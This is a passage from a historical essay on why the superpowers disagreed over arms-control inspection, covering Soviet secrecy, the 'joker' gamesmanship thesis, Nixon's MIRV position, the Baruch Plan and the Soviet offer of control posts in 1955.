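Exposure would also have upset Khrushchev's budget. Sergei writes in the American Heritage essay that Khrushchev had decided against matching American forces weapon for weapon. He cancelled a surface fleet for which the admirals wanted about 130 billion rubles between 1955 and 1965, and he kept the bomber force small, partly to pay for housing and agriculture. These savings were safer while Washington believed he had plenty of missiles. If inspectors had reported how few he had, he would have had to build more sooner or bargain over Berlin as the visibly weaker side.

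The secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. Shearer observes that a government that knows little about its opponent reacts to what the opponent might have, and so builds more weapons than the real threat requires. Forecasts of 400 or 700 Soviet missiles by 1963 gave Americans a reason to build more of their own, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state will accept an arms agreement only if it can see enough of the other side's forces to be confident that the other side is complying. But inspection that reveals this much may also leave the inspected state open to attack, so the two sides can fail to agree even when both would gain from having fewer weapons.

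Moscow lost the secret of how few missiles it had without admitting any inspectors. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. After that, Khrushchev could no longer hope to hide the shortage. No American attack followed, but he could not have known that in advance, so this doesn't show that his earlier fear of one was foolish. Weakness could still explain later refusals if Moscow was protecting the exact positions and readiness of its weapons, which an attacker would also want to know.

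### Secrets kept from Soviet diplomats

By the time of SALT I, some Soviet secrecy was directed at the country's own diplomats. SIPRI reports that early in the talks, the diplomats on the Soviet delegation knew little about the weapons under discussion or how their own armed forces deployed and tested them, and the officers on the delegation were reluctant to tell them. American satellites were already photographing the missile fields, so withholding basic facts about them from Soviet diplomats did little to protect the Soviet Union from attack, but it did help the officers keep control of the subject. The situation had improved considerably by the mid-1980s, though SIPRI cautions that outsiders had only fragmentary information about how the Soviet bureaucracy worked.

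When Semyonov handed over the Soviet figures in SALT II, he joked that he had repealed four hundred years of Russian history, adding that "maybe that's not a bad thing". The joke also suggests that secrecy had become a habit. American negotiators had long wanted agreed figures as a baseline for later talks, but they already had good counts from their satellites. If Moscow had kept such numbers secret only to hide its weakness, it would have had little reason to hesitate at a time of rough parity. Semyonov nevertheless treated the handover as a break with a habit that he dated to long before Soviet rule.

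The habit may have been stronger in some parts of the government than in others. Ralph Earle, the chief American negotiator late in SALT II, noted that the Soviet side was willing to accept seismic stations and even inspections under a complete test ban. He did not take this to mean it would accept inspectors under other agreements, such as a ban on chemical weapons. SIPRI suggests that attitudes may have differed between agencies. If so, an offer in one negotiation was weak evidence of what Moscow would accept in another.

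### Whether the refusals faded with parity

If Moscow resisted inspection to hide weakness, it should have become more willing to accept inspectors as its forces caught up. SIPRI's count of verification proposals shows no sign of this. Neither government's proposals for on-site inspection became significantly more or less frequent between 1960 and 1980. This is a weak test, however, because only six Soviet proposals in the whole sample contained intrusive monitoring, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

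Khrushchev's own dates also fit poorly with his explanation. He recalls that in his last years in office, Soviet military theorists calculated that the country could blast its enemies "into dust", and he offers this as a reason to stop resisting control. He lost power in October 1964, yet Moscow refused the inspections that President Johnson had proposed that January as part of his missile freeze. By Khrushchev's later reasoning, it could have agreed. The United States still had far more warheads, so he may have felt less secure in 1964 than he remembered. If not, Moscow had some reason besides weakness for keeping inspectors out.

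A principle of secrecy better explains the refusals after parity, but it doesn't easily explain the exceptions. Taken strictly, it would have ruled out the border inspections Khrushchev and Zhukov were ready to accept in the mid-1950s and the inspections Moscow agreed to in the 1970s. It also doesn't explain where Khrushchev drew the line in his talk with McCloy. He offered to allow inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields, but would let nobody near missiles or launch pads while the United States kept bases abroad. He said aviation was "retreating into history" and missiles were now the main weapon.

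He was offering access to airfields whose aircraft he considered obsolete, while protecting his missiles, the weapon he valued most and had fewest of. A leader hiding a shortage would do this, but so might a leader with plenty of missiles, since governments tend to guard their most important weapons most closely.

Khrushchev's memoirs suggest one reason the Soviet Union might have kept refusing inspection after it was no longer weak. He writes that leaders who want arms control must not let others intimidate them, and that in the Soviet Union the "others" were the military. Officers withheld figures even from Soviet diplomats. Because their influence depended on controlling this information, they had the same interest in keeping foreign inspectors out after the country had plenty of missiles.

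## The argument that Western terms were meant to be refused

According to the gamesmanship thesis, Washington often did not want Moscow to accept its inspection terms. Fear of attack and a habit of secrecy explain why Moscow would reject terms that Washington did want it to accept. But if American officials demanded inspection because they expected a refusal, the refusal is poor evidence of Soviet motives, since a government ready to disarm might have rejected the same terms.

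### The joker

Joseph Nogee, a political scientist at the University of Houston, wrote in *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960) that each side proposed plans that would please the public but included at least one feature the other side could not accept. He called this feature the "joker". The other side had to reject the plan, and the proposer could then accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (Spanier and Nogee, 1962) covered the subject at book length.

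One of Nogee's American examples comes from the test ban talks. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed that an international commission could supervise a halt to nuclear tests, with control posts on Soviet territory. The United States had been arguing that it needed more tests to develop a "clean" bomb and anti-missile missiles. It now accepted the Soviet idea in principle, but that summer it added the condition that both sides also stop making fissionable material for weapons, under international control. President Eisenhower had proposed such a cut-off in 1956 without tying it to a test ban. The Soviet Union was known to oppose foreign control over its atomic industry, so Nogee counts the new condition as a joker.

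His Soviet example is the 1948 proposal by Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate, that the major powers cut their armed forces by a third. The Soviet army was much larger than the American one and closer to the likely battlefields, while the United States needed a minimum number of men to staff its bases around the world. An equal percentage cut would have left the West permanently weaker on land, yet Moscow kept proposing it for years.

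Nogee also used the joker to explain why the two sides kept moving closer without reaching agreement. A government could give up one joker once it had another. In May 1955 Moscow dropped the one-third cut and accepted almost exactly the troop ceilings that the West had proposed in 1952, but only if states closed their military bases on foreign soil. Nogee took this condition to mean dissolving NATO. He thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones, because Moscow opposed general disarmament with controls more strongly than the West did.

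He conceded that some jokers may have been bargaining points and that others may have come from unresolved disputes inside a government, but he argued that they still prevented agreement. This is a much weaker claim than that anyone wanted a refusal. It is also hard to disprove, because a joker could explain why the two sides moved apart, and dropping one could explain why they moved closer.

### Inspection before anyone had agreed what to cut

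William Frye, an American writer on disarmament, reported that sceptics wondered whether the West was trying to provoke a Soviet refusal by demanding inspection before the two sides had agreed on reductions, especially as it had not said how large the reductions would be. Kokeyev and Androsov cite this as testimony that the West misused the issue of inspection, although Frye was only reporting a question others had asked.

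The question was still a good one, because Moscow would have had reason to refuse inspectors while the cuts were undecided, even if it had sincerely wanted to disarm.

The two Soviet diplomats found Frye's remark in Alva Myrdal's *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race* (1976). Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks for twelve years, thought the remark applied well beyond the period Frye had in mind. She held both superpowers responsible, as her subtitle makes clear.

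SIPRI uses another term for this tactic, "onus-shifting", which it credits to a historian. A government makes an offer it knows the other side will reject, so that the other side is blamed for the failure. SIPRI's examples include both Soviet calls for general and complete disarmament and American demands for inspection.

A government that expected Moscow to refuse its terms also didn't need to prepare for Soviet inspectors at home. When a senator suggested that Americans would not want communists in their defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not welcome "Soviet colonels" in its secret workshops.

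### Nixon and the multiple-warhead missile

The best-documented American case comes from SALT I. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States had capped its intercontinental missiles at 1,054, but MIRVs would let it double or triple the number of warheads on them. It began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968, before the Soviet Union did.

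Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted both sides to give up MIRVs and missile defences and stop adding launchers. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), President Nixon forbade him to present the plan. In a telephone call with Henry Kissinger in October 1969, Nixon treated MIRVs as the issue "we really want to hold the line on". Congress was pressing him to do the opposite, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for both sides to suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

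Kieninger argues that Nixon designed a MIRV ban that would placate Congress but that Moscow would reject, and that he and Kissinger added on-site inspection for this purpose. He cites no document in which either man says so. Smith, who took part in the talks, came to a similar conclusion. In his memoir *Doubletalk*, quoted by SIPRI, he says that Nixon told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviet side proposed a ban. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was very unlikely to agree.

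Inspection had a technical purpose if the ban covered deployment of MIRVs, because satellites could not count the warheads on a missile. But the United States expected that it could monitor flight tests by satellite or radar, and without tests neither side could be confident that its MIRVs worked. A test ban could therefore have achieved much of what a deployment ban would, without inspectors, if the two sides had agreed to it early enough. The United States had carried out seven flight tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

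The American proposal also placed no limits on MIRV production. A member of the delegation told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that this made the proposal unacceptable, because the Americans had already tested a MIRV and could have legally stockpiled thousands, while the Soviet Union could not even have tested one. The delegation asked for permission to add a ban on production while keeping the demand for inspection, but Washington refused.

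Moscow's counterproposal was just as lopsided. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper that defends the agreements, records that the Soviet side wanted to ban production and deployment but would not accept the inspectors needed to verify either ban. The proposal left out testing, where the Soviet Union was behind and needed to catch up.

Kissinger later gave two reasons for going ahead with MIRVs in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. They were the only funded offensive programme with which the United States could answer the Soviet missile buildup, and he had doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. He also says that Moscow ignored American hints that it should raise the subject of a ban. But Kieninger shows that in the exploratory talks of late 1969, Nixon would not let his delegation raise it either, or even explore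 Soviet views. Senior Soviet officials told the delegate whom WGBH interviewed that they believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing. This is unconfirmed, because Washington never offered a testing ban on terms that also stopped production.

If Nixon did design the offer to fail, the plan backfired badly. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles.

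### Why the demands may have been sincere

American leaders had good reasons to want inspectors. SIPRI finds solid documentary evidence that top US officials seriously feared a Soviet surprise attack. They also feared cheating, which Soviet secrecy would have made hard to detect. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt to MIRV testing in June 1969, they objected that it "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary".

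Presidents also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so thirty-four senators could block one. During SALT, negotiators worried constantly about Senator Henry Jackson, who focused on verification in the later debate. A president who thought satellites were good enough might still have asked for inspectors to win votes. This is a less convincing defence of Nixon's position on MIRVs, because the Senate had voted heavily for a resolution urging restraint. However, supporting a resolution commits a senator to much less than ratifying a treaty.

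The strongest evidence that American demands for inspection were sincere is that the United States dropped them for some agreements once it could check compliance by satellite. If inspection had been only an excuse, officials would have had no reason to drop it. The case of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) is suspicious partly because Nixon kept the demand while refusing to explore a ban that relied less on inspectors.

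Officials who feared cheating and officials who wanted no treaty at all could support the same inspection clause, and a president could use it to keep both groups in his coalition. The United States may therefore have had no single intention. Kokeyev and Androsov accept that the West sometimes wanted agreements it could verify, but they say that at other times it used verification to drag out talks in which it didn't want progress.

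### Three tests for a joker

To count as deliberate gamesmanship, an offer has to be one that the proposer made without wanting an agreement. Three questions help to identify such offers:

1. Do internal records show that the proposer preferred no agreement?
2. Did the proposer know that the other side would find the term unacceptable?
3. Did the proposer retreat when the other side moved closer, by withdrawing the offer or adding a new condition?

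The weakest evidence that a government wanted a term refused is that it knew the other side would find the term unacceptable. A government that needs inspectors may keep asking for them even if it expects to be refused. Retreat is more suspicious. Evangelista found that in 1955 Washington backed away from its own position after Moscow had moved toward it. But a government can also retreat because a new leader takes office or it discovers a flaw in its proposal.

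Internal records are the best evidence of a government's motives, but historians have far more of them for Washington than for Moscow. They can read transcripts of Nixon's telephone calls and the minutes of his National Security Council. Because of this imbalance, the American government would look worse even if both had been equally cynical.

The records show that Nixon wanted to keep MIRVs, and after more than twenty years of Soviet refusals he must have known how Moscow would respond to a demand for inspectors. There is weaker evidence that he would have withdrawn the offer if Moscow had accepted inspectors, since it never did. But he did refuse to close the production loophole when his own delegation asked him to.

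The argument seems to fit the early test-ban talks better than the later ones. In 1957 Washington openly preferred to keep testing, and it made the cut-off a condition after Moscow had accepted control posts, which looks like gamesmanship. But it officially dropped that condition early in 1959 and then reduced its demands for inspection. It first wanted the right to inspect any unidentified tremor, later asked for a share of them, then for 20 inspections a year, and under President Kennedy came down to eight and finally seven.

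If Washington was sure that Moscow would never accept more than three inspections, it could have lowered the number it demanded without risking an agreement. However, according to SIPRI, the American negotiators had an undisclosed fallback of six. A secret concession has no propaganda value, so they probably hoped to use it to get an agreement.

### The same tests applied to Moscow

Moscow must have known that the West would reject the one-third troop cut, because the West had repeatedly rejected it. When Moscow then accepted the Western ceilings, it added the closing of foreign bases as a condition, which resembles the American move on the cut-off two years later. Without Soviet records of what the leadership wanted, neither Soviet move proves that Moscow preferred the talks to fail.

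The two sides continued to argue over troop numbers after 1955, and both changed their terms. In 1956 the United States rejected the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men that it had once supported and asked for 2.5 million. Harold Stassen, the American negotiator, replied that Moscow had accepted the old figure without its conditions. In April 1957 the Soviet Union accepted 2.5 million as a first step, but insisted that the two sides agree at the same time to a second cut, to 1.5 million. The Americans then offered smaller later cuts, conditional on progress in settling political disputes. Nogee observes that by then the unacceptable conditions were mostly in the later stages of the plans, so each government could appear to be making concessions on the first stage.

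Khrushchev's 1959 plan for general and complete disarmament is also suspect, since he can hardly have expected the West to disband its armies within four years. Moscow timed some of its gestures carefully. It announced a unilateral halt to nuclear tests on 31 March 1958, just after finishing its own test series and shortly before the Americans were due to begin one.

Soviet conduct on the test ban is harder to dismiss. Moscow went from refusing on-site inspections to offering three a year, and it was the first to suggest unmanned seismic stations on signatories' territory. International scientists would have visited the stations to collect data and maintain the equipment. Nogee thought that Moscow's earlier acceptance of control posts had brought it a large propaganda gain, because resistance to control had always been its weak point with world opinion. But these steps were also real concessions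 on the issue where Moscow had been least willing to move. The United States did not accept the unmanned stations, so Moscow did not have to show that it would let the scientists in.

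## The Baruch Plan and international ownership of atomic energy

When the UN Atomic Energy Commission first met in June 1946, the United States had about eleven atomic bombs and no other country had any. A control plan had to set when the Americans would give up their bombs and what the Soviet Union would first have to open to foreigners. Stalin had already ordered the development of a Soviet bomb, so Moscow might have refused any effective plan.

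### Why the Americans did not trust inspection alone

The people who drafted the first American plan disliked inspection almost as much as the Soviet government did. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which took technical advice from five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. Another consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

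*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious scheme, which was to let each country run its own atomic industry, forbid it to make bombs and send inspectors to check. Wu (1972) explains why in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress.

Making a bomb and making reactor fuel involve mostly the same work. An inspector at a uranium plant would see the same ore and machinery in either case, so he would have to judge what the managers intended. To be sure that nobody was diverting material, inspectors would have to follow it through every step from the mine onward. That would take a great many experts in a quickly changing science, and the consultants doubted that good physicists would want to work as policemen. They also expected so many foreign inspectors to cause friction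 everywhere, and wrote that Americans would find them as obnoxious as anyone else would. Each government would still suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and thorium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. No country could then legally operate such a plant for any purpose. An observer who found a government running its own plutonium-producing reactor would not have to work out whether the plutonium was for power stations or bombs, because the reactor itself would be the violation.

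Countries would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained a contaminant that made it useless for bombs and was hard to remove. Denaturing was a guess about future technology, and Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice.

The Authority could not physically stop a government from seizing one of its plants. One of the group imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to throw out the international staff. The ruler would still need about a year to produce a bomb, and in that time the other member states could go to war and bomb the plant with ordinary explosives. Lilienthal accepted that the plan was only a warning device and argued that absolute security was unattainable.

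The consultants' plan reduced the amount of inspection, but it would have put an international staff permanently in charge of Soviet mines and reactors. A closed state might well have found that worse than visits from inspectors. Acheson seems to have thought otherwise. When John Hancock, a banker on the American delegation to the UN commission, said he preferred more inspection and less ownership, Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and they left the question unresolved.

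### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that other people had written. He kept the idea of an international authority but made several changes:

- He added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and no member of the Security Council could veto them.
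- He replaced ownership of the mines with "dominion" over raw materials, in a form that would vary from one deposit to another. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership, and the mining engineer on his staff doubted that the Authority could manage every deposit in the world.
- He explicitly demanded free entry and exit for the Authority's staff.
- He told the commission that the public had overestimated denaturing, and put less trust in the atomic work that countries would keep for themselves.

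According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history of the wartime bomb project and its aftermath, Baruch's one major change was adding enforcement. The consultants had left it out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material illegally and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He said the other powers could not spend that time debating, and the offender must not be able to block their response.

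Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz, whom Baruch consulted, doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them. The only punishment that mattered against a great power was war, and a Security Council vote would not make a war with the Soviet Union easier to fight, nor would a veto prevent one. An American memorandum of July 1946 pointed out that the UN Charter already allowed self-defence against an armed attack, and suggested that a treaty could define "armed attack" to include preparations for an atomic one.

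Abolishing the veto would have given Baruch little security, but it would have removed the Soviet Union's main protection in the United Nations, where the Western states and their friends regularly outvoted Moscow. The American government had itself insisted on a veto when it negotiated the Charter, because it would not let others order American troops into action. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought Baruch had given Moscow the wrong reason to object. Gromyko could defend the Charter instead of explaining what kind of control he would accept.

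The two sides may also have missed a chance to agree. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed that the control organ decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but nobody found out which cases it meant. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness, but Baruch had resigned at the turn of the year, so his successors were at least as responsible.

### What each side would have given up, and when

Baruch said that control would come into effect in stages and that the Authority's charter should set out the stages. Neither he nor his successors published a timetable. The Acheson–Lilienthal report was firm only about the first step, a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium, and left the timing of the rest to negotiation. The table lists the steps in the order that the report and Baruch's speech imply.

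| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Enough theory to explain its proposals | Nothing | Moscow learns some general science; Washington learns nothing about the Soviet programme |
| The treaty takes effect and the Authority surveys raw materials | Sole control of its ore, and more technical information | Sole control of its ore, and the power to keep the Authority's geologists out | Each learns how much uranium the other has; foreigners see remote parts of the Soviet Union |
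| The Authority takes over dangerous plants | Its plants for making uranium-235 and plutonium | Any such plants it has built, and the right to build more | The Authority learns how the American plants work and how far the Soviet programme has got |
| Control is fully effective | Its bombs, its right to make them and its knowledge of how to do so | Nothing more | The Authority learns how to make a bomb |

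The United States would have given up far more in total under the plan, but it would have given up its bombs last. If the plan had collapsed during the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs, its factories and a much better idea of where Soviet uranium was. The Soviet Union would have lost some secrecy and perhaps a year or two of work on its own bomb.

American officials wanted the plan carried out in stages. Acheson thought the first stage would show whether other countries were acting in good faith, and that the United States should stop if they weren't. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans would know what position they would be in if somebody double-crossed them. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to Truman, argued that giving up the American bombs in one step would leave Moscow with the stronger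 military because of its conventional forces. By June 1946 the US Army had shrunk to about 1.4 million men, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

Only the last step, disposing of the bombs, offered the Soviet Union much safety, and it had no date. The commission's majority said only that it should happen when control had reached a stage that "provided security for all participating States". The commission would decide when one stage was complete and the next could start, and the United States could count on ten of its twelve votes. A Soviet planner could therefore imagine opening his country's mines and reactors and then waiting indefinitely for the Americans to give up their bombs. The United States did not help matters by testing atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

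The consultants had foreseen this problem and left the stages out of their first draft, because a schedule drawn up in Washington would imply distrust and might prejudice other countries against the plan. They added a general discussion of them only because Acheson's committee insisted.

### Gromyko's answer

On 19 June 1946 Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing the Baruch Plan's order by putting disarmament before verification. Governments would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and they would destroy all their bombs within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. One committee would then study how to ensure compliance, while another worked on the exchange of scientific information.

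The proposed convention would have required the United States to give up its whole stockpile almost at once, while the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy. But the United States would have kept its plants and the people who knew how to run them, so it could have rebuilt its bombs faster than any other country could build its first. Without inspectors, the Soviet Union would have had to trust that the United States wasn't doing so. Either Soviet leaders trusted that they would find out through spies or the American press, or they didn't expect the proposal to succeed. Soviet negotiators admitted that once governments had signed the convention, nothing would guarantee a later agreement on control.

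In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. He told the commission that inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty and that its importance had been greatly exaggerated. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and said it would let the control organ interfere in a country's internal life. This objection was to foreign authority over Soviet industry, so getting rid of the American bombs would not have resolved it.

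The argument over sequence also prevented agreement on technical points. The following year the Soviet Union asked for an amendment requiring the destruction of finished and unfinished bombs. The Americans answered that the dangerous part was the nuclear material inside, because anyone who kept it could put it into a new bomb. The Soviet delegate agreed that the material should be preserved for peaceful use, but refused to discuss controlling it separately from destroying the weapons. The delegates also failed to agree on a definition of "destruction".

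### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission sent the report to the Security Council the next day. Some accounts say the Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan in the Security Council at the end of 1946, but the vote took place in the commission, where no member had a veto.

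The Security Council could not agree on the commission's first report and in March 1947 sent the subject back to the commission. A second report passed that September with the same ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland abstained. In June 1948, after the commission had announced that it was deadlocked, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving all the commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding.

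Gromyko had been attacking the plan since July 1946, so the Soviet abstention later that year is weak evidence that Moscow was undecided. Moscow lost nothing by abstaining, because it could still block the plan in the Security Council.

### The Soviet control proposals of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union finally described the control it would accept. An International Control Commission, within the framework of the Security Council, would periodically inspect uranium mines and atomic plants. Its staff would check the accounts and stocks, study how the plants operated, and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. Countries would continue to own their mines and plants and could do unrestricted atomic research. The Soviet Union presented this as a development of Gromyko's first proposal, which SIPRI takes to mean that the bombs still had to be eliminated before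 any control began.

This was much more than Gromyko had offered a year earlier, but the majority in the UN commission had two main objections to it.

Periodic visits would leave plants unwatched for long stretches. If a plant produced 200 kilograms of plutonium a year and reported 194, the missing 3 percent would be about enough for one bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki. A resident manager who controlled the plant's output would be more likely to notice the loss than an inspector who compared the books with the stock every few months. The Soviet Union opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country.

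The majority's other objection was that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored plants that a government had not declared. Special investigations required grounds for suspicion, which inspectors would have had trouble finding if they were allowed only into known plants. The majority's own plan gave inspectors wide powers to search for hidden plants, including by air survey. To make these powers more acceptable, the majority proposed in its second report that some searches require a court warrant or special consent.

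In April 1948 the commission resolved that the Soviet proposals ignored existing technical knowledge. That was too harsh, since international safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty later relied on similar inspections of declared plants. But those safeguards applied to countries that had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons while others kept theirs. In 1947 a single hidden bomb factory might have given its owner the only atomic weapons in the world, so the majority had good reason to ask for more than inspections of declared plants.

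The Soviet Union made one more concession in the autumn of 1948, when it proposed that the ban and the control convention take effect at the same time. It still rejected international ownership. A draft directive for the Soviet delegation that November stated that quotas on each country's production of atomic materials would be useless without a ban on the weapons.

### Stalin's bomb and Stalin's cables

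*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, discusses the Soviet side of the talks and introduces a set of cables from Stalin's personal papers. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote in New York. If the Authority had begun its uranium survey on time, it would have been asking for the ore the Soviet programme needed.

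The cables show why the Soviet Union began to talk about inspection. On 12 October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet disarmament proposals for omitting any mention of control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that inspectors for arms reductions and for atomic energy should be separate, because the first job would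 be temporary and the second permanent.

Molotov was working out how to argue the Soviet position in public, and nothing in Holloway's account suggests that he or Stalin discussed whether inspectors would find the Soviet programme. Holloway thinks their close attention to the talks does not mean they considered an agreement possible or even desirable. He also cites Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

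Gromyko's remark is the most direct testimony, but he made it four decades later, about a policy he had defended in public. The Soviet bomb programme is better evidence but is also inconclusive, because a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away, and the Americans kept building theirs throughout the talks.

### The historians' dispute

One side in the dispute holds that Stalin turned down a generous offer from the United States, which had a monopoly on the atomic bomb and proposed to hand its bombs, factories and secrets to an international body. Pilat (1988), in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that Moscow could not accept a plan that would have made its inferiority permanent. He calls the Soviet counter-proposals "unverifiable by design", meant to strip the United States of its nuclear forces without slowing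 the Soviet programme. This description fits the proposal of June 1946 very well, but fits the one of June 1947 less well, because inspectors with access to Soviet mines and plants would have learned a good deal.

Critics answer that the offer preserved the American monopoly for as long as Washington wanted. Larry Gerber, in *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982), is among the historians who question whether the United States was really offering to share control. The critics can point to the missing timetable and to how little the Americans thought about Soviet consent. Wu finds that the Americans set out to design an effective system and treated its acceptability to Moscow as secondary. They also thought they had time. Groves guessed that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Byrnes told Baruch's team that the Russians knew little about the subject.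 Bush and the chemist James Conant had correctly estimated three to four years, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), argued that neither government was willing to take the risks the other needed it to take. This is the most convincing of the three positions because it doesn't assume that either side was lying. Truman would not give up his bombs until he was sure that nobody else could make any, and Stalin would not stop trying to build one while the United States had them.

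Some people at the time thought a different approach might have worked. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development soon after the war, before suspicion hardened, but Washington consulted Britain and Canada first. Wu mentions a later suggestion that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if the Americans had recognized Eastern Europe as his sphere of influence, but she says nobody can prove or disprove it. Even a friendlier offer would have had to stop the Soviet programme to control anything. Moscow could probably have accepted a plan that destroyed the American bombs at once and left Soviet laboratories uninspected, roughly as Gromyko proposed, but no American government would have agreed to it.

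### Applying the three explanations

The argument that inspection without disarmament is espionage explains the Soviet objection to Baruch's stages, under which foreigners would have arrived before the American bombs were eliminated. It can also explain why Moscow would not let inspectors search the whole country in 1947, since a ban on atomic weapons would have left every army in place. It doesn't explain why the Soviet Union refused international ownership. The Soviet Union insisted on running its own atomic plants even after a future elimination of the bombs, when those plants would have been what inspectors were there to control.

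The historian Adam Ulam, quoted by Wu, thought that the Soviet regime most wanted to hide how weak the war had left it. John McCloy, who was on Acheson's committee fifteen years before he agreed the joint principles with Zorin, wondered aloud whether the plan might open up Soviet society, so a Soviet leader had reason to fear that. Stalin was also hiding a bomb programme that was much further along than most Americans believed. He would have kept inspectors out to hide either one, and the record of 1946 doesn't show which mattered more to him.

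The gamesmanship thesis is weaker for the Baruch Plan than for Nixon's offer on multiple warheads. Nobody has produced an American document showing that Truman or Baruch wanted a refusal, and the consultants who designed the plan assumed Soviet good faith. Baruch probably knew that Moscow would object to losing its veto, but he pressed for punishments in private as well as in public, which suggests that he believed in them. The evidence of Soviet gamesmanship is stronger, because Molotov proposed inspection bodies in reply to American criticism while the Soviet bomb programme went ahead.

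Moscow had two distinct objections to the Baruch Plan, one to the order of events and the other to foreign control of Soviet industry. We can't tell from this case how much of its resistance came from fear of inspectors and how much from determination to have the bomb, because every effective plan would have both let inspectors in and stopped the bomb. After its first atomic test in August 1949, Moscow no longer needed to keep inspectors out to get a bomb.

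## The Soviet offer of control posts in May 1955

The five members of the UN Disarmament Subcommittee met in private but expected to publish the transcripts eventually. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted several terms that the West had been proposing for years. The United States then had to decide whether it wanted them, so its response is better evidence of American intentions than the earlier Soviet refusals.

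### What Moscow accepted

The Soviet position had been shifting since September 1954, when Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that Moscow no longer insisted on an immediate, unconditional ban on nuclear weapons and would discuss a British and French plan for disarming in stages. In February 1955 Moscow again demanded the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, and in March it dropped the demand. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, call this "oscillation". The reversals gave Western delegates some reason to wonder how long any new Soviet position would last.

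The table, based on their comparison, shows what changed on 10 May.

| Issue | Western position, spring 1955 | Soviet position, March 1955 | Soviet position, 10 May 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A one-third cut for all five | The Western ceilings |
| Nuclear ban | After the conventional cuts, or late in them | Halfway through the conventional cuts | The Western timing |
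| Control organ | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One, with growing powers |
| Starting a new stage | When the control organ reports that it is ready | On fixed dates | On fixed dates |
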